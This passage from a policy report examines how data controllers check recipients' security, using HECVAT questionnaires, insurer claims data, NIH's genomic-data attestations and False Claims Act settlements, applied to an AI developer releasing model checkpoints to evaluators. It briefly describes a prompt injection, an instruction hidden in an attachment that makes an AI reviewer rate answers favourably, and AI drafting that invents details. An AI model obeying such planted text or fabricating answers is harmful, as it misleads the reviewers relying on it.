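Universities use scores more flexibly. Each HECVAT question has a default importance and a "compliant" answer that raises the score. EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains how reviewers can change both. A university that won't use a product's payment feature can leave the payment-card questions out of the total. It can also mark any question as non-negotiable so that a high total does not hide a failure on it. The reviewer then reads the explanations behind low scores, writes notes beside the answers and can return the form to the supplier for more detail. The supplier receives the same workbook, so it can look up which answers earn points.

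A developer could combine this with the department's fixed weights. It would set a few mandatory conditions for the checkpoints, such as individual accounts, MFA and a procedure for leavers, and use the total score only to decide how closely to look at the rest. The second applicant would then fail on removable media regardless of its total.

The first applicant could receive conditional approval. Its plan might promise MFA for everyone within 90 days. That is acceptable in a three-year supply contract, but a three-week evaluation would end before the fix arrived. The developer could instead release the documents now and the checkpoints once it has seen the new login settings. It could also require MFA immediately on the three machines used in the evaluation and later for the rest of the office. A missing FIPS validation might be acceptable if the encryption is otherwise sound.

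Applicants should have a chance to correct mistakes. When Defense Department staff conduct an assessment themselves, the contractor has 14 business days to supply more evidence or dispute the findings. Commercial follow-up often seems to end much sooner. In the RiskRecon and Cyentia survey, 81 percent of programmes reported that at least three quarters of their suppliers passed with no exceptions. The typical programme had two staff and assessed about 50 suppliers a year per person, which leaves at most about a week per supplier.

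Answers also go out of date, so EDUCAUSE asks suppliers to update the HECVAT at least once a year. It retired a shared index of completed forms in July 2025 after many had become outdated. The Defense Department's three-year interval can be shorter if a contractor's security changes or the programme is especially sensitive. For evaluators, a fixed interval matters less than changes such as a new cloud provider, a new subcontractor or an incident. The developer can ask for a short update before each release and require the evaluator to report such changes while it holds the data.

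### Whether the answers predict security

Insurers have the best data on this question, because they collect questionnaires before they sell a policy and later learn who makes a claim. For its 2023 study, Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers with a year of US claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. It reduced the answers to yes or no and calculated a "signal strength" for each question:

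*signal strength = P(incident | "no") ÷ P(incident | "yes")*

A value of 2 means companies answering "no" had incidents at twice the rate of those answering "yes". The highest value, 5.58, was for a question about software that enforces secure settings on a company's machines and restores them if someone changes them. Managing administrator rights on individual computers scored 2.92. Fixing serious flaws within a week, or aiming to, scored 2.19.

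The three questions about MFA scored much lower, at 1.25 for requiring it for remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts, and 0.84 for the most critical data or systems. Taken literally, a value below one would mean that companies that said yes had slightly more incidents, but Marsh McLennan reads it as no discernible effect. Companies that said yes to all three questions did better, with a combined value of 1.44. This supports asking where an applicant uses MFA, since a yes to any one question was weak evidence of fewer incidents.

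The study has serious limits. Marsh McLennan examined each question separately, so a safeguard may get credit for the effects of others that usually accompany it. About 96 percent of companies said yes to the question with the highest score, 5.58, so that score depends on the incident rate among the few that said no. Large companies may adopt more safeguards and also attract more attacks, which could explain the odd results for MFA. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance and security advice, and it used its own clients' data.

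Marsh's later findings are similar. By 2025 nearly every company had some form of MFA, so a yes answer did less to distinguish them, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9 percent lower likelihood of a breach than other MFA, and that each additional 25 percent of computers with software that detects attacks was associated with a further 10 percent reduction. These are correlations, but they concern how widely and how well a company uses a safeguard, which a yes-or-no question cannot measure.

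*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 academic and industry studies and similarly finds that how an organisation implements a safeguard matters more than whether it has one. Both authors list an affiliation with the cyber insurer Coalition, whose data the review includes. In a Microsoft study, MFA reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99 percent, but it ranked last among the eleven safeguards that Marsh McLennan tested across whole organisations. Uneven adoption within a company or stronger attackers might explain the difference.

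The review also shows that a yes answer can predict better security even when the safeguard it reports is not the cause. In one study, 69 percent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. MFA does not restore locked files, so having it was probably a sign of a better-run organisation. The answer is useful to a reviewer until applicants learn which answers count and adopt that safeguard without the others.

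Some of the risk has little to do with safeguards. Among web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. A small evaluator may therefore have few recorded incidents mainly because it is small, which would be little reassurance once it holds an unreleased model that a capable attacker wants. Insurance claims mostly record losses to the insured company, but an evaluator that leaks a developer's checkpoint may lose nothing itself and never file a claim.

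Underwriters interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) said that judging a company's security was partly subjective, and one specialist wanted to know how effective a company's controls were, not just which ones it had. Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the insurers' Geneva Association, say insurers still struggle to distinguish clients precisely by risk. They also cite a survey in which 76 percent of companies had increased their security spending to apply for insurance. A questionnaire may therefore improve an applicant's security even when the answers predict little, if the applicant has time to act before receiving the data.

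Many reviewers distrust the answers they receive. In the RiskRecon and Cyentia survey, only 34 percent said they believed suppliers' responses, and 14 percent were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. RiskRecon sells security ratings, an alternative to questionnaires, and recruited many of the respondents at its own workshops, so these figures may overstate the distrust. They are also old, though the Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) repeats the 34 percent without a date. Ratings are limited too, because an outside scan can check web and mail servers but not the laptop on which someone will open the checkpoint.

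### The cost of answering, and AI-written answers

Eight of the 15 Danish firms that Asadi and colleagues studied had fewer than ten employees, and a firm of that size has nobody whose only job is to answer questionnaires. The work is especially frustrating when two clients word nearly the same question differently, because the firm can't reuse its answers unchanged. Henry (2019) reports a RiskRecon estimate that each additional question costs between $11.62 and $34. At those rates a 300-question form would cost roughly $3,500 to $10,000, though the estimate again comes from a company that sells an alternative. That could be a large part of the fee for a short evaluation, so a developer that sends everyone the full form may end up favoring evaluators with large compliance departments.

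Shared forms reduce the work of answering questionnaires. A supplier can give the same completed HECVAT to every university, and cloud providers can point customers to their published CAIQ. Evaluators could likewise complete one common form and add a page for each developer about the people, machines and data involved.

Many applicants keep a bank of old answers, which a language model can turn into a completed questionnaire in minutes. This helps most with questions that differ only in wording. But the model works from what the applicant has written before, which may not match what the applicant does. If the applicant's policy requires accounts to be closed within a day of someone's departure, the draft will probably say that they are, even if a former contractor's account was left open. The model may also invent a plausible detail to fill a gap. When every answer is fluent, reviewers lose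 the information they used to get from vague or clumsy ones.

The developer can allow AI drafting, which would be hard to detect anyway, but require a named person to confirm each important answer and attach evidence from the system concerned. An AI agent with read-only access to the evaluator's account system could improve the answers by listing the accounts without two-factor authentication instead of paraphrasing the policy. The evaluator would have to limit the agent's access and know whose servers it runs on.

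AI can also help the reviewer. Panorays' *Are traditional vendor questionnaires failing cybersecurity teams*, from a company in the supplier-risk business, recommends using it to set priorities and to monitor suppliers between questionnaires. A model can compare 300 answers with their attachments and detect that the evaluator claims MFA for everyone while its exported settings exempt two accounts. It can also miss the exemption, or rate the answers favourably because an applicant hid an instruction to do so in an attachment. A person at the developer should therefore check the exported settings directly for the few conditions that decide whether the checkpoints are released.

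## How a signed attestation releases data: the US National Institutes of Health

NIH uses the same security standard as the Defense Department, NIST SP 800-171, but asks applicants for a promise instead of a score. Since January 25, 2025, anyone requesting human genomic data from an NIH repository has had to attest that the data will be secure under that standard. In fiscal year 2023, NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data and approved around 78 percent of them, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

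### From the form to the download

Suppose a geneticist at an American university wants genetic and medical data from a diabetes study. NIH keeps the data, without the participants' names, in its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). As the principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, she fills in a data access request describing her planned research and ticks a box about security.

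*Modification of Original dbGaP Authorized Access Forms* (Currie, 2025) sets out the wording that NIH sent to the White House budget office for approval in January 2025. By ticking the box, the geneticist attests that the data's security will meet at least NIST SP 800-171 or the equivalent international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, as NIH's security best practices stipulate. If she wants to use a cloud service, she ticks a second box to request permission and to attest that the provider will secure the data to the same minimum. She also has 2,000 characters to name the provider and its security standard and to describe how she will use the service. On the older form, applicants had to state only what type of cloud service they wanted and what they would do with it.

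The request then goes to the university's signing official, who attests that all the university's own systems, cloud providers and other outside systems that store or analyse the data will secure it to that minimum. Under the older wording, the official certified that the IT director, the investigator and the other users had reviewed NIH's best practices, and that the university's security rules were sufficient to protect the data. The new statement names a definite standard, so a false attestation is easier to expose. But it no longer mentions the IT director, who is probably best placed to know whether it is true.

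Read literally, these boxes cover what will happen to the data, not the present state of the servers, but NIH staff interpret them more broadly. In January 2025 webinars, staff said researchers attest that their institution has assessed its systems against the standard and has either put the safeguards in place or made a plan to do so, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices*. An investigator who ticks the box without asking her university could face compliance action if the statement is misleading, in addition to any legal penalty, and NIH might treat the matter as a security incident.

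A data access committee of NIH employees then reviews the request. It checks that the form is complete and that the research fits the consent the participants gave. If participants agreed only to diabetes research, the committee should reject a plan to study schizophrenia. The committee also considers whether the research could harm a group of people, for example by encouraging discrimination. NIH no longer gives access to institutions in six "countries of concern", including China and Russia. If the committee approves the request, the geneticist can download the data.

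| Who | What they state or review | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | The data's security will meet the standard | The university's assessment of itself |
| Principal investigator, if she uses a cloud service | The provider will meet the standard too | The provider's name and the standard she says it follows |
| Signing official | Every system that holds the data will meet the standard | The university's assessment of itself |
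| Data access committee | The research fits the participants' consent and is unlikely to harm a group | The research plan and the limits on the dataset |
| Nobody at NIH | Whether the university has encrypted its disks or locked its server room | Nothing, unless NIH suspects an incident |

The last row comes from NIH officials, who told GAO that they did not proactively audit such safeguards. They said they looked at how an institution had carried out the requirements only when they had reason to believe something had gone wrong.

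### What counts as compliance

NIH (2024) set the terms in a two-page document on security best practices for users. Only users outside the US who cannot follow NIST SP 800-171 may use the ISO standards instead. The tick-box wording omits this restriction, so a US researcher who reads only the form could conclude that an ISO certificate is enough. NIH accepts both Revision 2 and Revision 3 of the NIST standard, and the wording does not require researchers to state which one their university used.

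A plan of action and milestones weakens the promise much more. According to *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) by COGR, an association of research universities, COGR asked NIH to postpone the January deadline. NIH refused but published guidance that allows an institution to deviate from the standard if it has implemented the safeguards to the best of its ability and has a plan for the rest. To count as compliant, the institution must at least compare its systems with the standard and write a plan for the gaps it finds.

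NIH does not collect these plans, so it cannot distinguish a university with two missing safeguards from one with forty when both tick the same box. It told universities to close the gaps "without unreasonable delay" but let them set the dates. Unlike the Defense Department, NIH treats a university with a plan as if it already complied. This was probably a reasonable start, since a strict rule would have cut many laboratories off from the data or tempted them to sign falsely. It would be safer if NIH asked how many gaps each university has and when it expects to close the last one.

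The ABCD Study, an NIH-supported project that follows the development of children's brains, lets applicants use its data even if their institution is not compliant. Its *NIST attestation language* (2026) has a box for these applicants. Those who tick it acknowledge that they may not download or store individual-level data and must analyse the data with the tools inside the project's own platform. On most forms, applicants who cannot answer yes have to give up on the data, so this option removes a strong reason to exaggerate. The box's wording is less successful. It covers an institution that does not meet the standard "or" does not have a plan, which read literally includes a university with a plan and some remaining gaps, although the attestation published by the ABCD Study (2025) says institutions with plans "will be considered compliant".

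The promise covers the systems that handle the data, not the whole university. Those systems include the geneticist's own workstation if she opens the files on it. The promise also covers data she derives from the files, such as lists of individual genetic variants. Encryption must comply with the federal standard FIPS 140-3. The rule applies whether or not NIH funds the research, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

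NIH is stricter with the repositories that hold the original data, which normally follow a more demanding standard, NIST SP 800-53. If a repository uses NIST SP 800-171 instead, NIH requires an independent assessor to attest that this gives sufficient protection. A leak from a repository could expose many studies at once, which justifies more caution. However, a thief who wants one particular dataset can look for the university with the weakest security among those that have downloaded it.

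Researchers reapply every year, and the signing official makes the same attestation again. Researchers whom NIH had approved under the older rules could keep following them until their project ended or came up for renewal. *NIH GDS Security Standards Update*, a notice from Washington University in St. Louis, gives April 2, 2025 as the date from which new and renewing users had to attest, which suggests that the change took effect unevenly. An investigator who moves to another university must close the project and apply again from there. This is sensible because the old university's attestation doesn't cover the new one's computers.

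### Software developers and AI models

Developers, who build or maintain the repositories, can also see the data, and NIH has separate terms for them. These terms cover work on the repositories themselves that is funded by NIH or another federal agency, and NIH told COGR that it expected the terms to affect few awards. A geneticist who writes a program for her own analysis is still doing research and uses the ordinary request.

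The current version is NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026). The lead developer submits a statement of the intended work to a special committee, and the developer's institution certifies that the statement is truthful and that the developer is in good standing. Postdoctoral fellows, students and trainees cannot lead such work. Access lasts two years, and everyone involved must review security training. They must tell NIH about a breach or a suspected violation within 24 hours and send a detailed written report within three business days of that notice. The institution must then provide documents verifying that it has carried out the repairs, although it did not have to prove before the incident that its safeguards existed. NIH can suspend access immediately for a violation and revoke it without giving a reason.

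An AI model trained on genomic data may reveal some of that data to people who use it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) therefore classifies a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may train such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. They may not paste the data into a public AI tool.

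NIH described these limits as interim, pending further guidance, and its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked researchers how to prevent leakage. For now, a laboratory that has spent a year training a model must keep renewing the project or delete the model. A copy on a former student's laptop would break the rule, but NIH would be unlikely to find it.

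### What universities did

NIH does not inspect universities' systems, so universities had to decide how much to check before signing the attestation. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025) explains that the university adopted its policy because the attestation creates a risk for it if the data turn out to be somewhere that doesn't meet the standard. New projects must keep their data in the university's central research computing facility or another certified facility. Projects with data on individual laboratories' servers must move the data to one of these facilities when they renew their agreements with NIH.

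Departments may keep their own large computing clusters at their own expense. They must hire an outside company to find gaps in compliance, review and attest to their compliance internally every year, and have an outside party do the same every three years. They must also give the documents to a university security officer before the university attests to NIH. Washington University excluded its ordinary Box, Azure, Amazon and Google cloud environments because the way it had set them up did not meet the standard. The same companies may offer other services that would.

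In 2026 the university began requiring attestations from its own users. Under WashU's *User Attestation & Training Requirement* (2026), everyone who uses the central facility must sign one each year and complete ten minutes of training, even if they never touch NIH data. Those who had not done so by September 30 would lose some or all of their access. The university's statement to NIH therefore depends partly on its users' statements. Unlike NIH, the university runs the computers, so it can check some of those statements against its own records.

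Most NIH repositories ask applicants how they will protect the data, so Virginia Tech gives its researchers a description of its secure systems to paste into their requests. The security staff know the systems better than a geneticist does, so the shared text should be more accurate than anything she would write. But it remains true of her project only as long as she keeps the data on those systems.

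Meeting these requirements costs money. The University of Southern California's *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026) says requests will now involve storage costs and recommends that researchers budget for them in grant proposals. COGR called the costs substantial, particularly for universities starting without a compliant system. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC, 2025) objected to duplicated infrastructure, expensive outside assessments and a timetable of less than a year for rebuilding complex systems. It asked federal agencies to agree on one version of the standard and to match the requirements to the risk.

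NIH had already answered questions about cost and timing at its January 2025 webinars, where staff said universities had known about the rule since July 2024 and had flexibility through self-assessment and plans of action. NIH chose NIST SP 800-171 because other agencies already used it and it fits with other federal security rules. It does not regard genomic data as "controlled unclassified information", the category NIST wrote the standard for, and it has no plans to require the Defense Department's certification. NIH's rules do not require universities to pay for outside assessments, but some have decided that signing without one is too risky. The institutions that sign therefore now bear the cost of checking, which is highest for the most careful ones.

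### What the auditors found

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, audited the older system's handling of investigators outside the US in *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019). NIH's policy described security training as essential and strongly recommended that foreign institutions have a security plan, but NIH verified neither. The auditors also selected 20 requests from foreign investigators and found that NIH's committees had approved all of them in accordance with its policy, under a procedure that did not include checking security.

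NIH agreed to require security plans, and to require training if a study found that feasible. It refused to add controls to verify that applicants had met these requirements. It argued mainly that an institution takes on the responsibility when it signs, and that separate controls for different kinds of investigators would be inefficient and hard to enforce. It also argued that people who wanted to misuse the data would be acting from bad intentions, not a lack of training. That is a fair criticism of training, but it also applies to attestations, since such people would sign them anyway.

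NIH had a stronger objection to the inspector general's evidence. The report relied heavily on an FBI agent's testimony about a "theoretical risk" to American industry, and the auditors had not verified the FBI's conclusions. They reported no misuse of the data by a foreign investigator. The inspector general replied that if NIH considered its controls sufficient, it should assess the risk and have a senior official sign a document accepting that risk.

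GAO had more data in 2025, from an NIH list of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not regard as violations of data management or security. Seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers, and another seven involved research outside the approved request. In three cases, unapproved people had used the data. The rest included cases where institutions had stored data on servers without proper protection.

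NIH learned of these violations from researchers' annual renewals, closing reports and self-reports, and from whistleblowers. Seven known breaches in almost six years is a small number for a system with tens of thousands of requests a year, but the true number could be much higher. A university that never noticed a break-in could not have reported it, and a renewal form is unlikely to reveal that a disk was unencrypted. NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported a violation themselves and corrected it quickly, which makes sense because the agency depends on their reports.

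NIH officials told GAO that the volume of research would make comprehensive reviews difficult. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is in the same department, does review the security of researchers who use one of its genomic datasets, on child development. CDC staff visit them at least once every two years, but the agency had received only 11 requests for that data since fiscal year 2018. An AI developer with a dozen outside evaluators is closer to CDC's position than to NIH's, and could not easily cite volume as a reason for never reviewing their security.

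GAO recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively, and NIH agreed. In September 2025 NIH (2025) issued required security and operating standards for its repositories, which took full effect on February 25, 2026. The standards include logging, auditing and checks on the identity of the researchers and institutions that use the data. This was a considerable change from January 2025, when NIH staff said at the webinars that they recorded the investigator's name, institution and research plan but did not track individual users. GAO now lists its recommendation as implemented.

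The new logs should help NIH notice a suspicious user or work out who downloaded a stolen file. They are less useful for checking the attestation, because they don't record what happens to the data after they leave the repository. When GAO explained why it closed the recommendation, it mentioned the audit trail and standard reviews of requests, but no inspections of universities' own systems.

Keeping the data in one place makes monitoring easier but doesn't ensure that it is done properly. NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to collect health and genetic data from at least a million people, requires researchers to work on its cloud platform. The programme audits compliance at random, and the platform sends an alert if someone moves a large amount of data. In a later audit, HHS OIG nevertheless found that NIH had not ensured that the organisation running the programme's data centre limited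 users' access as its policy required or fixed security weaknesses on time. Digital Health Insights' *NIH’s flagship precision medicine program faces cybersecurity gaps, OIG warns* reported the findings in November 2025. This time NIH agreed with all five recommendations.

NIH also relies on self-reporting outside data access. GAO's *Research Security* (October 2026), which examined how NIH handles foreign interference in the research it funds, found that NIH generally did not check researchers' disclosures against sources beyond the required ones unless it received an allegation. NIH received 697 allegations between 2017 and 2025 and found disclosure violations in 264 of those cases (38%). Researchers who attract allegations are not typical, so this rate is weak evidence of how honest other researchers are.

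### The draft policy of 2026

The attestation at first applied to about 20 genomic repositories. Since February 25, 2026, it has applied to downloads from every repository on NIH's controlled-access list, according to the University of Southern California's *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026). By June the list had 43 repositories, including some with no genomic data.

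In December 2025 NIH proposed going beyond the repositories with a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, which would cover all NIH-supported research that generates human data (NIH, 2025). Institutions would have to protect eleven types of data "throughout the data lifecycle", including genomic data, personal health data, precise locations and facial images. Researchers could share such data openly only if the participants had explicitly consented and the institution judged the risk to be very low, or if a law or an international agreement allowed it. Repositories outside NIH's list could hold the data if they reviewed requests in advance, authenticated users, restricted access from countries of concern and followed a standard such as NIST SP 800-171.

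NIH said it wanted to replace overlapping policies with one set of requirements and to respond to new privacy risks. It also cited a 2024 executive order on foreign access to Americans' data, GAO's recommendation on monitoring, and the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which required genomic data-sharing policies to account for national security risks.

CASC supported these aims in its March 2026 comments but worried about the draft's scope. It read the draft as applying NIST SP 800-171 to all the listed data from the moment a laboratory or clinic produces them. This requirement is not explicit in the draft, which mentions the standard only as an example of what a repository needs. But the draft does not explain what "protected" means before the data reach a repository, so a cautious university lawyer could easily read it as CASC did.

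Revision 2 of the standard requires staff to escort visitors in the protected area. CASC argued that in a clinic that collects research data while treating patients, staff could not do this without disrupting care. CASC asked NIH to state which protections it wants at each stage.

Universities have also found it hard to build shared supercomputers that fully meet the standard, which suits offices and their cloud equivalents. CASC suggested that NIH draw on NIST SP 800-234, which explains how such systems can use substitute safeguards without losing much performance. It also asked for a clear distinction between data that need protection and summaries that do not, so that researchers could move heavy calculations to less restricted machines. CASC complained, too, that repositories' instructions were often out of date and lacked the technical details needed to connect from a locked-down system,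 which makes researchers more likely to download the data somewhere less secure.

The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology also asked NIH to clarify what institutions would have to do (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*). The consultation closed on March 18, and NIH released the responses in April as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). NIH appears not to have issued a final policy by early December 2026. The geneticist's request would therefore still go through on two people's attestations, and her university could still base its promise on a plan that NIH has never seen.

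## Checking the answers and punishing false ones

How much a data controller learns from a ticked box like NIH's depends on how many applicants would tick it without having the safeguards.

### When a yes is informative

Suppose a share *q* of applicants is secure and truthfully says yes, and a share *f* of the insecure applicants says yes as well. The chance that a yes is true is then

*P(secure | yes) = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × f)*

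Suppose 100 evaluators apply to an AI developer and 60 of them are secure, so *q* = 0.6. If *f* = 0.8, 32 of the 40 insecure evaluators also say yes. The developer receives 92 yeses, of which 60, or 65 percent, are true, barely better than the 60 percent it would have assumed without asking. If it adds a check that catches 70 percent of the false answers, only about 10 of the 32 get through, and 86 percent of the remaining yeses are true. If the check also wrongly failed a tenth of the secure evaluators, that share would fall only to 85 percent, but six secure evaluators would lose access.

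Two checks that each catch 70 percent of the 32 false answers would together miss about three if they worked independently, but often they don't. For example, if the developer reads the evaluator's password policy and then interviews the person who wrote it, it may get the same wrong answer both times.

The developer can also discourage false answers before anyone gives them. Lying doesn't pay if

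*p × L > G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *L* is what getting caught would cost the applicant, and *G* is the gain from lying. Suppose a false yes wins an evaluator a job worth $100,000 in profit. If the developer would detect the lie one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $1 million, which many small evaluators couldn't pay. If it would detect the lie half the time, anything above $200,000 is enough. With small applicants, better detection is therefore usually more realistic than a larger fine, although the prospect of losing all future work also raises *L*.

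The condition applies only to deliberate lies. An evaluator that believes its false answer expects no penalty, so the threat of one does not change its answer. A penalty for careless answers can still give it a reason to check its answers before signing.

### What each check tests

The checks below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
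| Document review | Whether policies and plans exist, agree with each other and cover the right systems | Whether anyone follows them |
| Interviews | Whether the people who do the work know the procedures | Systems and habits that nobody mentions |
| Scans | Missing updates and unsafe settings on particular machines that day | Machines missing from the scan, and what staff do with the data |
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of a company's controls on one date | Whether the controls go on working |
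| SOC 2 Type II | The design of the controls and how they worked over several months | Systems outside the description, and anything after the period ends |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the organisation manages its security risks systematically | Whether a given safeguard protects a given machine |
| Site audit | Safeguards on the machines and in the rooms that will hold the data | Changes after the auditors leave |

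A document review is good at finding contradictions, such as an evaluator reporting five users when its account list has nine. Interviews work best when the developer talks to people separately. For example, it could ask the system administrator and a recently hired researcher how the evaluator closes the account of someone who leaves. If they describe different procedures, the evaluator may not have a set procedure. A scan checks machines directly instead of relying on what people remember, but it covers only the machines the evaluator lists, so it will miss an old laptop that the evaluator has forgotten.

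The accountant's report known as SOC 2 comes in two types. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, as of a single date. A new evaluator can get one soon after it sets up its controls. A Type II report adds tests of whether the controls worked, usually over three to twelve months. For example, the accountant might pick a sample of the people who left during that period and look up when the company closed their accounts.

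The company's own management sets the scope by writing the system description and choosing which categories the report covers besides security, which is compulsory. Confidentiality is optional, though it is probably the category an AI developer cares about most. The company may also exclude a subcontractor such as its cloud provider. An evaluator could therefore send a clean Type II report that covers only the website through which it delivers results to clients. The developer should read the system description first and then the test results, since a report can give a favourable opinion and still list individual failures. If the period the report covers ended months ago, the company may offer a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed. This letter is another self-attestation, which no accountant has examined.

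For ISO 27001 certification, an organisation assesses its risks, chooses safeguards, checks whether they work and fixes those that don't. An outside certifier reviews the documents, then audits the practice, and normally returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. Here too the organisation sets the scope. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the safeguards it uses from the standard's catalogue of 93 and justifies leaving out the others. The developer should ask for this statement, because the certificate is usually only a page or two long. An organisation can be certified after documenting its decision to accept a risk, even if the developer would not accept that risk.

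Applicants usually choose and pay their own accountants and certifiers, which gives these assessors a reason to be lenient. For audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A developer could likewise stop relying on an evaluator's SOC 2 report when the evaluator moves to a new cloud provider.

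A site auditor can choose what to test. She can ask an engineer to copy a harmless file to a memory stick, try a former contractor's login, or pick a machine that isn't on the list. The visit is expensive, and an applicant that knows the date can tidy up beforehand. For a three-week evaluation, a video call like those the Danish firms held might be enough, if the developer's own staff choose which screens to see.

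### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

A lax outside check can be worse than none. The formula for a yes assumed that every secure applicant gives one, but with a voluntary seal, many secure organisations don't bother to apply. If a share *s* of the secure organisations and a share *f* of the insecure ones obtain the seal, then

*P(secure | seal) = q × s ÷ (q × s + (1 − q) × f)*

When *f* is larger than *s*, an organisation with the seal is less likely to be secure than the average one. With *q* = 0.6, *s* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.5, the chance that it is secure falls from 60 percent to 47 percent.

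*Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found what economists call adverse selection among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, and the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A likely explanation is that a dubious site gains much more from a seal than a site people already trust.

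The comparison in Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* covered more than 500,000 popular sites. Edelman used trustworthiness ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see which sites sent spam. By this measure, 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy. In the paper, Edelman disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

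TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It said that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to be certified, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. This doesn't contradict Edelman's result, because a certifier can reject 12 percent of a bad pool and still admit too many bad sites. A better objection is that TRUSTe tested whether sites gave people an informed choice about how their personal information was used, and a site that does so can still send a lot of email. But visitors who saw the seal probably didn't make this distinction. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better in Edelman's data.

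A compulsory attestation avoids part of this problem, because secure applicants have to sign too. But selection can still happen before anyone signs. A small, honest evaluator may read the requirements, see that it can't meet them all, and withdraw, while a careless one signs anyway. The controller is then left with a worse pool of applicants, even though all of them have signed.

### False scores and the False Claims Act

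The clearest evidence about false answers comes from US defence contractors, who report their own NIST SP 800-171 scores on a scale from −203 to 110. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to show that anyone stole data. A private person can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

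MORSE, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142 and found that only about 22 percent of the required controls were in place. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company, MORSE left the 104 in the government's database for almost eleven more months. By the time it entered a corrected score, its head of security had sued and the government had sent a subpoena. MORSE paid $4.6 million and admitted these facts, but not that it knew the 104 was wrong when it reported it. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

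Georgia Tech reported a single score, 98, for its whole campus in December 2020. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that the campus had no single IT system and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. It also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had run no antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. A reviewer who saw only the 98 would have found nothing odd about it, but one email asking which machines it covered might have exposed the problem.

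The university's research corporation strictly denied the allegations in its Department of Justice *Settlement Agreement*, and no court has decided whether they were true. The settlement was smaller than many had expected. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) notes that Penn State had paid $1.25 million in an earlier case. Kanu, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025), in *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags*, think the amount probably reflects the value of the contracts and an effective defence.

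Two more contractors settled in the autumn of 2026. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay more than $2 million over allegations about one network between 2020 and 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which share an owner, paid $13 million without admitting liability. This was the largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act so far, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The ILC companies' consultants had found dozens of missing controls in 2018 and again in 2024. The parent company said it had resolved the issues before it settled, according to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026).

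| Contractor | Score it reported | Score from other evidence | Payment | Who sued first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSE (2025) | 104 | −142, from its own consultant | $4.6 million | Its head of security |
| Georgia Tech (2025) | 98 | None, because the 98 allegedly described no real system | $875,000 | Two former members of its cybersecurity team |
| Honeywell Aerospace (2026) | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | $2,042,518 | A former employee |
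| ILC (2026) | None for Astrospace; for Dover, one that allegedly broke the scoring rules | −59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024, if it had had the security plans that a score requires | $13 million | Its former director of security |

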